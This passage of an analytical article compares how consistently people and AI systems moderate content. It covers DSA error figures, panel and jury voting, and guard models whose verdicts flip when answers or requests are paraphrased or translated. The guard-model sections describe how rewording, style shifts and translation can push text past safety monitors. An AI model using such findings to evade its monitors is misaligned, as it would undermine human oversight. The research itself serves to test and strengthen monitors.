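| Doxxing (exposing private details) | 91%, 78% | 84% | 57% | 1 of 2 |
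| Sexually explicit | 45%, 67% | 56% | 39% | 1 of 2 |
| Hate speech | 58%, 50% | 54% | 46% | 0 of 2 |
| All | 66% on average | 65% | 54% | 6 of 10 |

The AI system published seven of the ten comments and the professionals approved five. Cohen's kappa was low for every pairing: 0.19 between users and the AI, 0.09 between users and professionals, and 0.20 between the AI and professionals. Two users picked at random would disagree about 40% of the time, so a typical user agreed with the AI more often than with another user.

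Barnoy found that users' decisions were reliably closer to the AI's than to the professionals', by 10 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 11). That interval accounts for the choice of users but not the choice of comments. The result depends heavily on three comments that the AI published and professionals blocked. The gap would have shrunk by more than half if the professional had approved just one of them, the doxxing comment. Only one professional decided each case, and another moderator, or the same one on another day, might well have approved it.

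The three groups had slightly different tasks. The AI system determined whether a comment could appear before a person had checked it, while professionals applied the publisher's rules. Users were asked what should happen to the comment. In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal, and in another 38% they said it wasn't toxic at all.

Users who wanted a comment removed didn't always agree on why. Most chose one of the five categories as their reason, but about four in ten of those choices differed from the category the comment was supposed to represent. A monitor could therefore match people's removal decisions and still often disagree with their reasons.

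These are only ten comments, and users saw them without the thread or the article. The professionals made their decisions in the live system and may have known more.

### What platforms count as an error

Large platforms publish error figures based on far more decisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out how they must report under the Digital Services Act. Since July 2025 they have had to report their automated moderation's accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were justified) and recall (the share of violations it caught).

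Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025. They can be checked against one another, because every mistake is either a missed violation or a wrongful removal. If all three figures describe the same set of decisions, the share of the content that broke the rules must have been

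(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

The last column of the table gives the result.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
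| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Surely fewer than three quarters of the posts on X break its rules, so X must have calculated its figures on content already under suspicion. Facebook's figures look more like those for ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless and accuracy is close to 100% even if the software misses half the violations. YouTube's accuracy on users' content is no better than that of software that removes nothing. Snapchat's three figures can't come from one set of decisions, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%. It may have averaged the results of different systems.

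TikTok seems to define recall in an unusual way. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, software acted on 93.8% of violating content before anyone reviewed it, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. The 93.8% can only cover violations that TikTok knew about, so a harmful video that nobody noticed would not count as a miss. The definition of accuracy may have changed. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the new templates applied, and the figure for the second half was 91.8%.

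An error in this sense is a decision that a later check didn't confirm, and checkers make mistakes too. If every removal by TikTok's software had been correct but checkers had wrongly rejected 2.4% of the removals, the company would have reported the same precision of 97.6%. Checkers who tended to defer to the software would make its precision look higher than it was.

Appeals produce much higher figures. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems since the Act took effect. On a personal blog, Maynard calculates a rate of 39.1% for the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, counting only complaints with a reported outcome. But people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, notes that many people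 whose posts are wrongly blocked never appeal, and that some groups are more likely to appeal than others.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 2,900 decisions in which the centre could review the content, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. On hate speech, it overturned 70% of decisions to leave content up and 45% of decisions to remove it. In another 7,400 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default, so these cases can't be used to judge whether the platform had been wrong.

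The differences between these measures are clearest within a single company. TikTok's precision implies that 2.4% of its automated removals in the EU were wrong. Worldwide, it reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and removed 175 million, a ratio of 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 49% of the TikTok removals it reviewed, though it reviewed only 83. These figures can all be correct, because they describe different sets of decisions.

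Even less information is available about human moderators. The European Commission lets platforms report accuracy figures for their human reviewers but does not require it, and no large platform appears to have published any for 2025 or 2026. Without them, outsiders can't check claims like Meta's that its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes than people.

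## Whether juries and review panels decide more consistently

When one person decides a case, the outcome depends partly on who that person is and when they see it. Platforms could reduce this variation by having several people judge each case. These reviewers could vote separately, as when researchers take the majority label from several raters, or discuss the case first, as a jury does. If either method produces more consistent decisions, a group's verdict would be a better target for an AI monitor to match than one person's.

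### What a majority vote does to inconsistency

Suppose that each of three raters would flag a comment with probability 0.85, the value that fits the one-in-four repeat disagreement in the relabeling studies. If they judge independently, the chance that at least two of them flag it is

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

If 85% of raters would flag a comment, two raters would disagree about it about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). Two panels of three, each deciding by a majority of independent votes, would disagree about 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). A monitor that always flagged the comment would look more accurate when scored against panels, because it would match 94% of panel labels but only 85% of individual labels.

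The benefit depends heavily on how clearly people lean one way.

| Chance that each rater flags the comment | Two single raters disagree | Two panels of three disagree | Two panels of five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.85 | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At 0.5, voting doesn't make decisions more consistent, because the majority of an odd number of coin tosses is still a coin toss. Real comments are a mix of clear and uncertain cases. If raters were certain about half of the comments and tossed a coin for the rest, two raters would disagree on 25% of them, and so would two panels of any odd size. The actual benefit of voting is probably somewhere between this extreme and the 0.85 row, since the majority label changed on 11.6% of comments in the hate speech relabeling study.

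Majority voting makes structured errors, which all the raters share, more frequent. If each rater has a 15% chance of noticing an insult, a panel of three will flag it 6% of the time, so the panel's decisions are more consistent than a single rater's but also more often wrong.

For the same reason, a panel can be more sensitive to wording than one person is. Suppose that softening a comment lowers each rater's chance of flagging it from 0.85 to 0.40. One rater would give the two versions different labels 57% of the time, and subtracting the 26% repeat disagreement leaves a rewording effect of about 32 percentage points. For panels of three, the same calculation gives 63% minus 11%, or about 52 points. Voting reduces random variation but leaves the systematic reaction to the words. But when raters clearly lean the same way on both versions, voting reduces the rewording effect too. If their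 chance of flagging the comment fell only from 0.95 to 0.85, the effect would be about 9 points for one rater and 5 for a panel.

### Juries that met again without knowing it

Jurors who talk to one another no longer judge independently, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them. Earlier research suggested that discussion might make groups erratic, because a chance remark early on could lead the same people to a different verdict. This is hard to test by reconvening a jury, because members who recognize one another may try to repeat their earlier verdict.

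In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) had jurors discuss a case by text under pseudonyms. They later brought the same people together to decide a similar case, but changed the pseudonym that each juror's colleagues saw, so everyone appeared to be meeting strangers. The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra.

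Juries that deliberated gave consistent verdicts on the paired cases about 63% of the time. The researchers also formed "nominal groups" by combining the decisions of people who had never talked to one another, and these were consistent only about 46% of the time. Hu and colleagues report that juries were as consistent as individuals and clearly more consistent than the nominal groups. The JD Supra article makes the stronger claim that groups are more likely than individuals to decide consistently.

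That result is a problem for anyone who relies on majority votes, because combining opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent. The calculation above assumes that every rater has the same chance of flagging a comment. If their chances differ, a panel can be less consistent than its members are on average. In a panel of three, for example, one person might always vote to remove a certain kind of comment, another might always vote to keep it, and the third might be equally likely to vote either way. The first two always repeat their votes and the third does so half the time, for an average of 83%. But the third person's vote decides every case, so the majority repeats its verdict only half the time.

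Even this can't explain a figure as low as 46%, because a group whose leanings stay the same will, on average, repeat its answer to a yes-or-no question at least half the time. Either the groups had more than two verdicts to choose from, or the paired cases differed enough to push opinion in opposite directions, or the shortfall was due to chance. Since the cases were similar but not identical, some of the changed verdicts may have been justified. The 63% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 74% of labels that raters repeated when they saw identical text.

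Hu and colleagues attribute the juries' consistency partly to group polarization, meaning that discussion strengthened the opinion most members already held. Polarization alone would produce the same verdict as a vote taken before the discussion. Perhaps discussing one case also gave people firmer views, which they brought to the next. The new pseudonyms hid the other jurors' identities, but people could still remember their own arguments.

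Polarization is less reassuring for a platform that uses many juries. The experiment tested whether the *same* jury would decide similar cases alike, but a user whose post is removed will want to know whether a different jury would have kept it. If one jury starts out two to one for removal and another two to one against, discussion could turn that narrow difference into opposite unanimous verdicts.

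AI judges can be swayed by a majority that gives no real reasons. In one test in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), each judge saw verdicts that supposedly came from six others. The researchers had drawn these verdicts at random and attached stock justifications with no content. Excluding a few cases where the fake verdicts were tied, 89.5% of the judges that changed their verdicts moved toward the random majority. Developers who take gold labels from a vote among several models would therefore do well to collect the votes before the models see one another's answers.

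### Predicting which comments need a panel

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators judged comments already posted to large Reddit forums. Two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and on 13% of 134 in the other. Across the studies, their judgments differed from what had actually happened to the comment 26–28% of the time. These rates are well above those in the logs Alipour and colleagues studied, where at most 7.8% of comments were disputed, which suggests that a lot of disagreement does not show up in such logs.

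Venire is a tool for finding comments that moderators are likely to disagree about. A language model learns from a forum's moderation log how each moderator tends to decide, then predicts what each would do with a new comment. If the predictions are split, or if most go against the decision a moderator has just entered, Venire recommends a panel. The comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have cast their own vote, which keeps the votes independent.

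Koshy and colleagues simulated panel review with a public dataset of comments that each had five toxicity ratings. They treated one randomly chosen rating as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, they drew a second rating, plus a third if the first two differed, and then checked whether the outcome matched the majority of all five. The best strategy was to send the comments where the initial decision was furthest from the predicted majority view. With that strategy, sending just over 30% of comments improved consistency as much as sending all of them.

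A more realistic test had crowd workers enforce the r/ChangeMyView forum's rule against rudeness and hostility. The training set had 3,280 comments instead of about 80,000, and only one person had labeled each comment, as in most moderation logs. This time about 60% of comments had to go to a panel. Each panel adds one or two reviews, so 100 comments would need 160 to 220 reviews, compared with 200 to 300 if every comment went to a panel.

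Sending panels the comments on which raters seemed most likely to disagree hardly improved consistency. These comments are near the bottom of the voting table, where another opinion is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Panels helped more when a moderator had probably made an unusual decision about a comment on which most colleagues would agree.

Disagreement was also hard to predict. Workers guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree about a comment, with a small bonus for each correct guess. Both the workers and the model were right 62% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments lacked such a consensus, so always predicting consensus would have been correct about 61% of the time.

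The measure of consistency also overstates how consistent panels are, because the panel members' own ratings count toward the five-person majority. If all five raters tossed coins, a single rating would match their majority 69% of the time and a panel of three would match it 81% of the time. Panels would appear to be 12 points more consistent, even though two separate panels would still disagree on half the comments.

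Most of the eight Reddit moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought consistency was desirable, and one said that in an ideal world every post would go to a panel. The moderator from r/ChangeMyView argued that people of all political views will stop taking part unless they feel fairly treated. But five of the eight were concerned about workload. One, who had a full-time job and a child, agreed with the other moderator "enough" and doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort. Another said a decision that takes three days is useless because nobody is reading the post by then.

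Six moderators later tried Venire on real comments from r/ChangeMyView, in a copy of the queue where their decisions had no effect. They started panels when they were unsure, and most also considered one when the model's prediction differed from their own decision. When the two matched, they often took this as a reason not to start a panel. This saves work, but it could hide shared errors. If a forum's moderators have always overlooked insults without swear words, a model trained on their decisions will predict that everyone would keep the next such comment, and it will never reach a panel. Nobody has yet reported using Venire in a live community, so its effect on real decisions is unknown.

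### The price of a second and third opinion

For a large platform, whether to have several people review each post is mainly a question of money. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's own policy. Their agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows for more than two raters. Among the eight languages, it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The lead author also checked every tweet that at least one person had labeled hateful, so the majority vote alone did not determine the final labels.

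The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review them from the top down. Three moderators judge each tweet, and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour for English, each judgment costs 20 cents, or 60 cents per tweet.

On these assumptions, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost roughly $66 million a year, or about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Tonneau and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because platforms probably review less thoroughly. Two thirds of the cost, about $44 million, pays for the second and third opinions. A platform could spend less by asking a third moderator only when the first two disagree, as in the Venire simulations. The verdicts on a yes-or-no question would be the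 same, and if two moderators disagreed 26% of the time, the total cost would fall by about a quarter.

The benefit of the extra opinions is harder to estimate, because the simulation counts a hateful tweet as dealt with once it reaches the reviewers. The voting calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a platform can collect 300 judgments and each moderator is right 85% of the time. Moderators working alone could review 300 hateful posts and remove 255 of them. Panels of three could review only 100 and would remove 94. But moderators working alone would also wrongly remove 15% of the harmless posts they reviewed, compared with 6% for panels. In practice the difference in hate removed would be smaller, because the software ranks the most likely violations first, so the extra 200 posts would contain fewer of them.

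Many platforms would probably choose coverage. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that even with the staff Twitter reported having in 2023, three-person review would have prevented only about a quarter of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Researchers who need gold labels to test a monitor have a much easier task because they label a fixed set of posts once. At the same wage and speed, three opinions on each of 10,000 posts would cost $6,000, and five $10,000.

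## Guard models scored on paraphrases of the same answer

Running a guard model on twenty versions of a sentence costs almost nothing, while paying three people to judge one comment is expensive. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's verdict changes when a text is reworded, an experiment that nobody seems to have run on human moderators. Pinneri and Louizos did this with six freely available guard models. In one of their examples, a guard model gave the answer "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. With a decision threshold of 0.5, it would have allowed the first refusal and blocked the second.

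### From one answer to a label flip

For the test, Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on implicit hate speech. It then rephrased each answer several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The same model checked whether each paraphrase meant the same thing as the original, and Pinneri and Louizos discarded those that failed. A guard model then scored each original answer and its remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

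The *label flip rate* is the share of original answers with at least one paraphrase that scores on the other side of the threshold. This measure suits cases where someone is trying to evade a guard model, because they can keep rewording and need to succeed only once. It overstates the problem for ordinary writers, who write only one version.

Qwen's judgment of what counts as a paraphrase is a weak point. Pinneri and Louizos checked it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs Qwen accepted, 64% met the researchers' standard of at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. Accepting only the pairs on which Qwen was at least 98% confident raised that to 92%, but Qwen then found just 6.5% of all the pairs that met the standard. They mention this kind of filter as an option but don't make clear what cut-off they used. The problem is probably smaller in the experiment,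 because every candidate there was meant to be a paraphrase, while many of the pairs in the check were about different things.

Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second version lets authorized people in. The model scored "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" at 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" at 0.02. The first could come from a court notice and the second is a familiar taunt, so a human moderator might well treat them differently too.

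Two sets of paraphrases written by people avoid much of this difficulty. One set consists of ways to decline a request, the other of ways to agree with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95 across the prompts. But guard models take the user's prompt as input along with the answer, and with some prompts the score was far lower. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored as much as 0.96 lower than the reference refusal on the same prompt. Both answers decline to help, so there seems to be no good reason to rate one as safe and the other as almost certainly unsafe.

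### Six models in three confidence bands

Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original answers into three bands by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table gives the label flip rate in each band and the average they use as a headline figure.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
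| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 44.53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 50.91% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 27.87% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 28.36% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 29.82% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 34.99% |

Flips are unsurprising in the ambiguous band, where a small change in score can cross the threshold. They are more worrying in the confidently unsafe band, where every answer scored 0.25 or less but 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that scored above 0.5. Confidently safe answers almost never flipped.

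Some of this asymmetry may be regression to the mean. If a guard model scores nearly everything as safe, a very low score is unusual and may be partly due to an accident of wording that a paraphrase removes. Qwen may also have softened hostile answers when it rephrased them. And the bands are based on the guard's own scores, since nobody labeled these answers by hand. If "Don't let anyone in" was harmless, the 0.90 for its paraphrase corrected a mistake in the original score.

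The averages in the last column are easy to misread. Llama Guard 3 8B's 44.53% is the plain mean of its three bands:

(50.00 + 83.33 + 0.25) / 3 = 44.53

The headline flip rate of 34.99% would be the share of all answers that flip only if each band held the same number of answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not give those numbers, but ShieldGemma 2B's rates of 53.12% and 51.35% equal 17 out of 32 and 19 out of 37, so two of the bands may have held 32 and 37 answers. If the confidently safe band held about 2,230 answers and 11 of them flipped, these counts would reproduce all the flip rates published for the untrained model. In total, 47 of 2,299 answers would flip, or 2.0%. Other counts would also fit, so 2% is only an illustration, but the true share is probably much closer to 2% than to 35%.

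Rates from small bands are also imprecise. If ShieldGemma 2B's confidently unsafe band really held 32 answers, the 95% interval around its 53% rate would be roughly 36% to 70%, and most of the differences between models in that column could be due to chance.

The number of paraphrases per answer is also missing. The flip rate rises with that number, so without it readers can't calculate how often a single rewording changes a verdict, which is the figure needed to compare guard models with people.

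The averages can also change even when every verdict stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos apply temperature scaling, a standard way to make an overconfident model's scores less extreme. It moves every score toward 0.5, and the strongest setting they used turns a score of 0.98 into 0.69, for example. No score crosses 0.5, so the verdicts and flips don't change. Yet ShieldGemma 2B's average fell from 34.99% to 1.00%, presumably because thousands of stable answers moved from the confidently safe band into the ambiguous one and diluted the flips there.

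### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to repair the guard models. They took sets of paraphrases, had the guard score each one, computed a shared target for the set, and adjusted a small number of added weights so that every score moved closer to the target. For a set of *n* versions with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and target *t*, training reduces the average distance

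(|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

Computing this distance needs no human labels, which saves money, but it also means the formula doesn't take into account whether a text is harmful. For example, a guard that gave every text a score of 0.9 would have a distance of zero.

The choice of target matters a great deal. It could be the mean or median of the scores, but Pinneri and Louizos propose a skew-aware target, which depends on how the scores are distributed. If most versions score low and a few score much higher, the target is at about the 25th percentile, near the low cluster. If most score high and a few score lower, it is at about the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is at about the 40th, slightly below the middle.

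If a guard model scores five versions of an answer at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the mean is 0.45, the median is 0.30 and the skew-aware target is 0.25. All three targets would count as unsafe, but the two high scores pull the mean almost to the threshold.

The next table compares the targets. Flip rates are for the ambiguous band, averaged over the three larger or three smaller models. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, the benchmark with human safety labels. Changes in accuracy are relative to the untrained model's, so +2.75% is about 2 percentage points.

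| Target | Larger models: flips | Larger models: accuracy | Smaller models: flips | Smaller models: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.3% | | 59.0% | |
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.71% | 3.2% | −1.29% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.60% | 12.0% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.75% | 31.7% | +2.36% |

The mean clearly did best at reducing flips, but Pinneri and Louizos found that it worked largely by raising scores, in some models so much that none remained in the confidently unsafe band. A guard that calls nearly everything safe will rarely contradict itself, but it will also let harmful answers through. The rise in scores probably isn't the whole explanation, because the smaller models have no reported rate for the confidently safe band either, which suggests that in at least one of them the scores bunched up in the middle.

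Training toward the skew-aware target is risky too, not just training toward the mean. When most versions in a set score high for safety, it raises the scores of the rest. If the low-scoring version was "They should go back to their own country" and the others sounded like court notices, the guard would learn to ignore the only version in which the hostility was plain.

### What the repair gained

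Pinneri and Louizos report that skew-aware training cut flip rates by an average of about 58% across the six models. They also give flip rates split at the threshold, which show more clearly where the improvement came from.

| Guard model | Average of bands | Flips among answers scored unsafe | Flips among answers scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
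| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

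(The averages after training for the larger models don't match their published bands. Granite Guardian 8B's bands average 5.3%, for instance, and not 9.1%.)

After training, answers that the guard scored unsafe became less likely to flip in all six models, which is a real gain against evasion. But answers scored safe, which seem to be the great majority, became more likely to flip in five of the six. On the illustrative counts for ShieldGemma 2B, if about 2,200 answers still scored as safe after training, 3.56% of them would be 78 flips, compared with 47 in the whole set before training. The total number of flips could therefore have risen even though the headline average fell by 81%.

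Accuracy rose in five of the six models, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points across all six. Pinneri and Louizos take this as a sign that the guards learned something about meaning, because accuracy can only change if some verdicts do. But verdicts would also change if the guards had only become stricter. The skew-aware target is below the middle for symmetric sets, so it tends to lower scores, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the trained guards with untrained ones at a higher threshold. Both ShieldGemma models also stayed below 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, so their increased stability is of little use on this benchmark.

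Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained guards on styles absent from their training: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Untrained guards flipped far more often on these than on ordinary paraphrases. Even among confidently safe answers, between 6% and 49% had at least one version that the guard called unsafe. Training lowered the flip rate in 14 of 18 combinations of model and band. The exceptions were confidently safe answers for both sizes of Llama Guard, and both ambiguous and confidently safe answers for Granite Guardian 8B. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on confidently safe answers rose from 19% to 27%.

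Training brought Llama Guard 3 8B's scores for one pair of sentences closer together, but the verdicts still differed. Before training, the model scored a demand not to display the Mexican flag in the United States at 0.21 and a version in pirate speak at 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.12, but both verdicts had reversed.

### Newer models and other things to reword

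The six guard models are now old, and no test from 2026 seems to have repeated the whole design on their successors. Several tests are similar, but they use different models or reword something other than the answer.

The closest study is *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), in which six LLM labelers judged ten rewritten versions of each of 300 chatbot answers, mostly about topics such as credit scores, visas and hiring. Raw agreement across versions on whether an answer was safe ranged from 78% to 99%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

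Raw agreement and alpha rank the models differently. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict 98.9% of the time, so anyone choosing a monitor by raw agreement would pick it. But it called nearly every answer safe, and its alpha was only 0.13. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 98.7% agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict only 84.8% of the time but had the highest alpha, because it used both labels often.

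Some changed verdicts in this study may have been justified. The rewrites included a more enthusiastic and a more cautious version of each answer, and caution is arguably part of what makes financial advice safe. Other changes may have been due to chance, since the labelers ran at settings that allow some randomness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not measure how often the labelers' verdicts changed on identical text.

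Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) did include such a baseline in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards for AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending an email or making a payment). Before each action, the guard reads the user's request and the steps so far and decides whether to block the action. They kept 1,220 actions unchanged and reworded only the user's request, in six ways ranging from typos to a human paraphrase. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces.

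The placebo alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 6.1% of those of GLM 5.2. Without this control, both models would have looked very sensitive to wording. After Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the placebo's effect, rewording changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose model's verdicts. The verdicts of guards built specifically to watch agents changed by 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures count each rewording separately, so they are bound to be lower than a rate that counts an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict.

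They also concern a smaller part of what the guard reads. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict under any rewording, and it gave the same 3,660 verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. It was stable because it ignored the words that changed, so we can infer little from this about how it would judge a reworded threat.

Translating the request had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. The human raters who judged hate speech in German and English were, if anything, a little steadier across languages. Some of the guards' changes were concentrated in a few requests. Another guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92% when a question about hotels in Paris was translated into Turkish.

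Rewording the policy a monitor applies can also change its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators unanimously certified as equivalent. They counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the changes that occurred when a model reread the identical policy. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 6.5% for two other small models. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model tested, showed no extra changes, although it changed 6.3% of its verdicts when it reread the identical policy.

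Weng and colleagues also counted all flips, including those under rewrites that deliberately shifted the policy's emphasis. For the four small models, 18–43% of these flips came from equivalent policies applied to cases that human annotators had found clear. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figure was 31%. Since rewording caused no extra flips in that model, that 31% probably reflects the model disagreeing with itself on repeated runs, which is a separate fault from sensitivity to wording.

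Even the job title in a model's instructions may affect its judgments. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that a set of prompts describing the model as a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently led it to call more answers harmful than sets calling it a "senior AI safety evaluator" or an expert in safety assessment. The prompts were otherwise meant to be equivalent. Human raters have a similar weakness, since they changed their labels when the layout of a form changed.

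### Paraphrased requests to the answering model

A chatbot may also respond differently when a user rewords a request, which is a separate issue from how a monitor judges the response. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tested 20 language models on 115 sets of dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each set had five wordings of the same request.

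On average, a model answered all five wordings safely in 53.24% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21.39%. In the remaining 25.37%, some answers were safe and others were not. This share is not comparable to the quarter of labels that human raters changed in the relabeling studies. Five answers are more likely to be mixed than two, and most of the models could have given a different answer to the *same* wording on a second try, which Uppaal and colleagues did not measure.

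Their results also depend on a monitor, because a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every answer. Four people also graded a sample, and on a scale from 0 to 3, the model rated the harm in dual-use answers 0.71 points lower than they did. If the model also graded borderline answers inconsistently, it would have made some uniform sets look mixed.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses one wording of a harmless request and accepts another. They too tested the models that answer requests, not guard models. A company that runs a chatbot behind a guard model would need to know how rewording affects both models, because a reworded request can change the chatbot's answer, and the guard can then score the new answer differently.

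### Several models applying one policy

Two monitors can disagree about the same post under the same rules, even without rewording. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, along with its moderation policy. Two of the researchers had labeled every post, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.813, and a third had settled their disagreements.

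On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the four leading models all scored an F1 of 0.92 for telling unsafe posts from safe ones, but their specific labels differed. Agreement between two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less affected than kappa when one label dominates. Gemma often labeled a post "sexual" where Qwen labeled it "porn", which might only change the warning on the post. Gemma also labeled some posts rude that Qwen labeled safe, and that difference decides whether a post gets a warning at all.

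The models also differed in which rules they relied on. Given the same policy text of about 3,000 words, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness in the "rude" cases, while Qwen cited the exceptions to it. Varying how much of the policy a model received changed only 4–5% of its predictions, so most of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences in interpretation.

Specialized guards did worse than general-purpose models. On 1,000 random posts, fewer than 30 of which broke the rules, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it is based on scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a newer guard designed to follow any policy it is given, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13. Developers train such guards mainly to check chatbots' prompts and answers, so moderating these posts is harder than the task they were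 built for. Still, even a guard that scores every paraphrase the same way can apply another organization's rules inaccurately.

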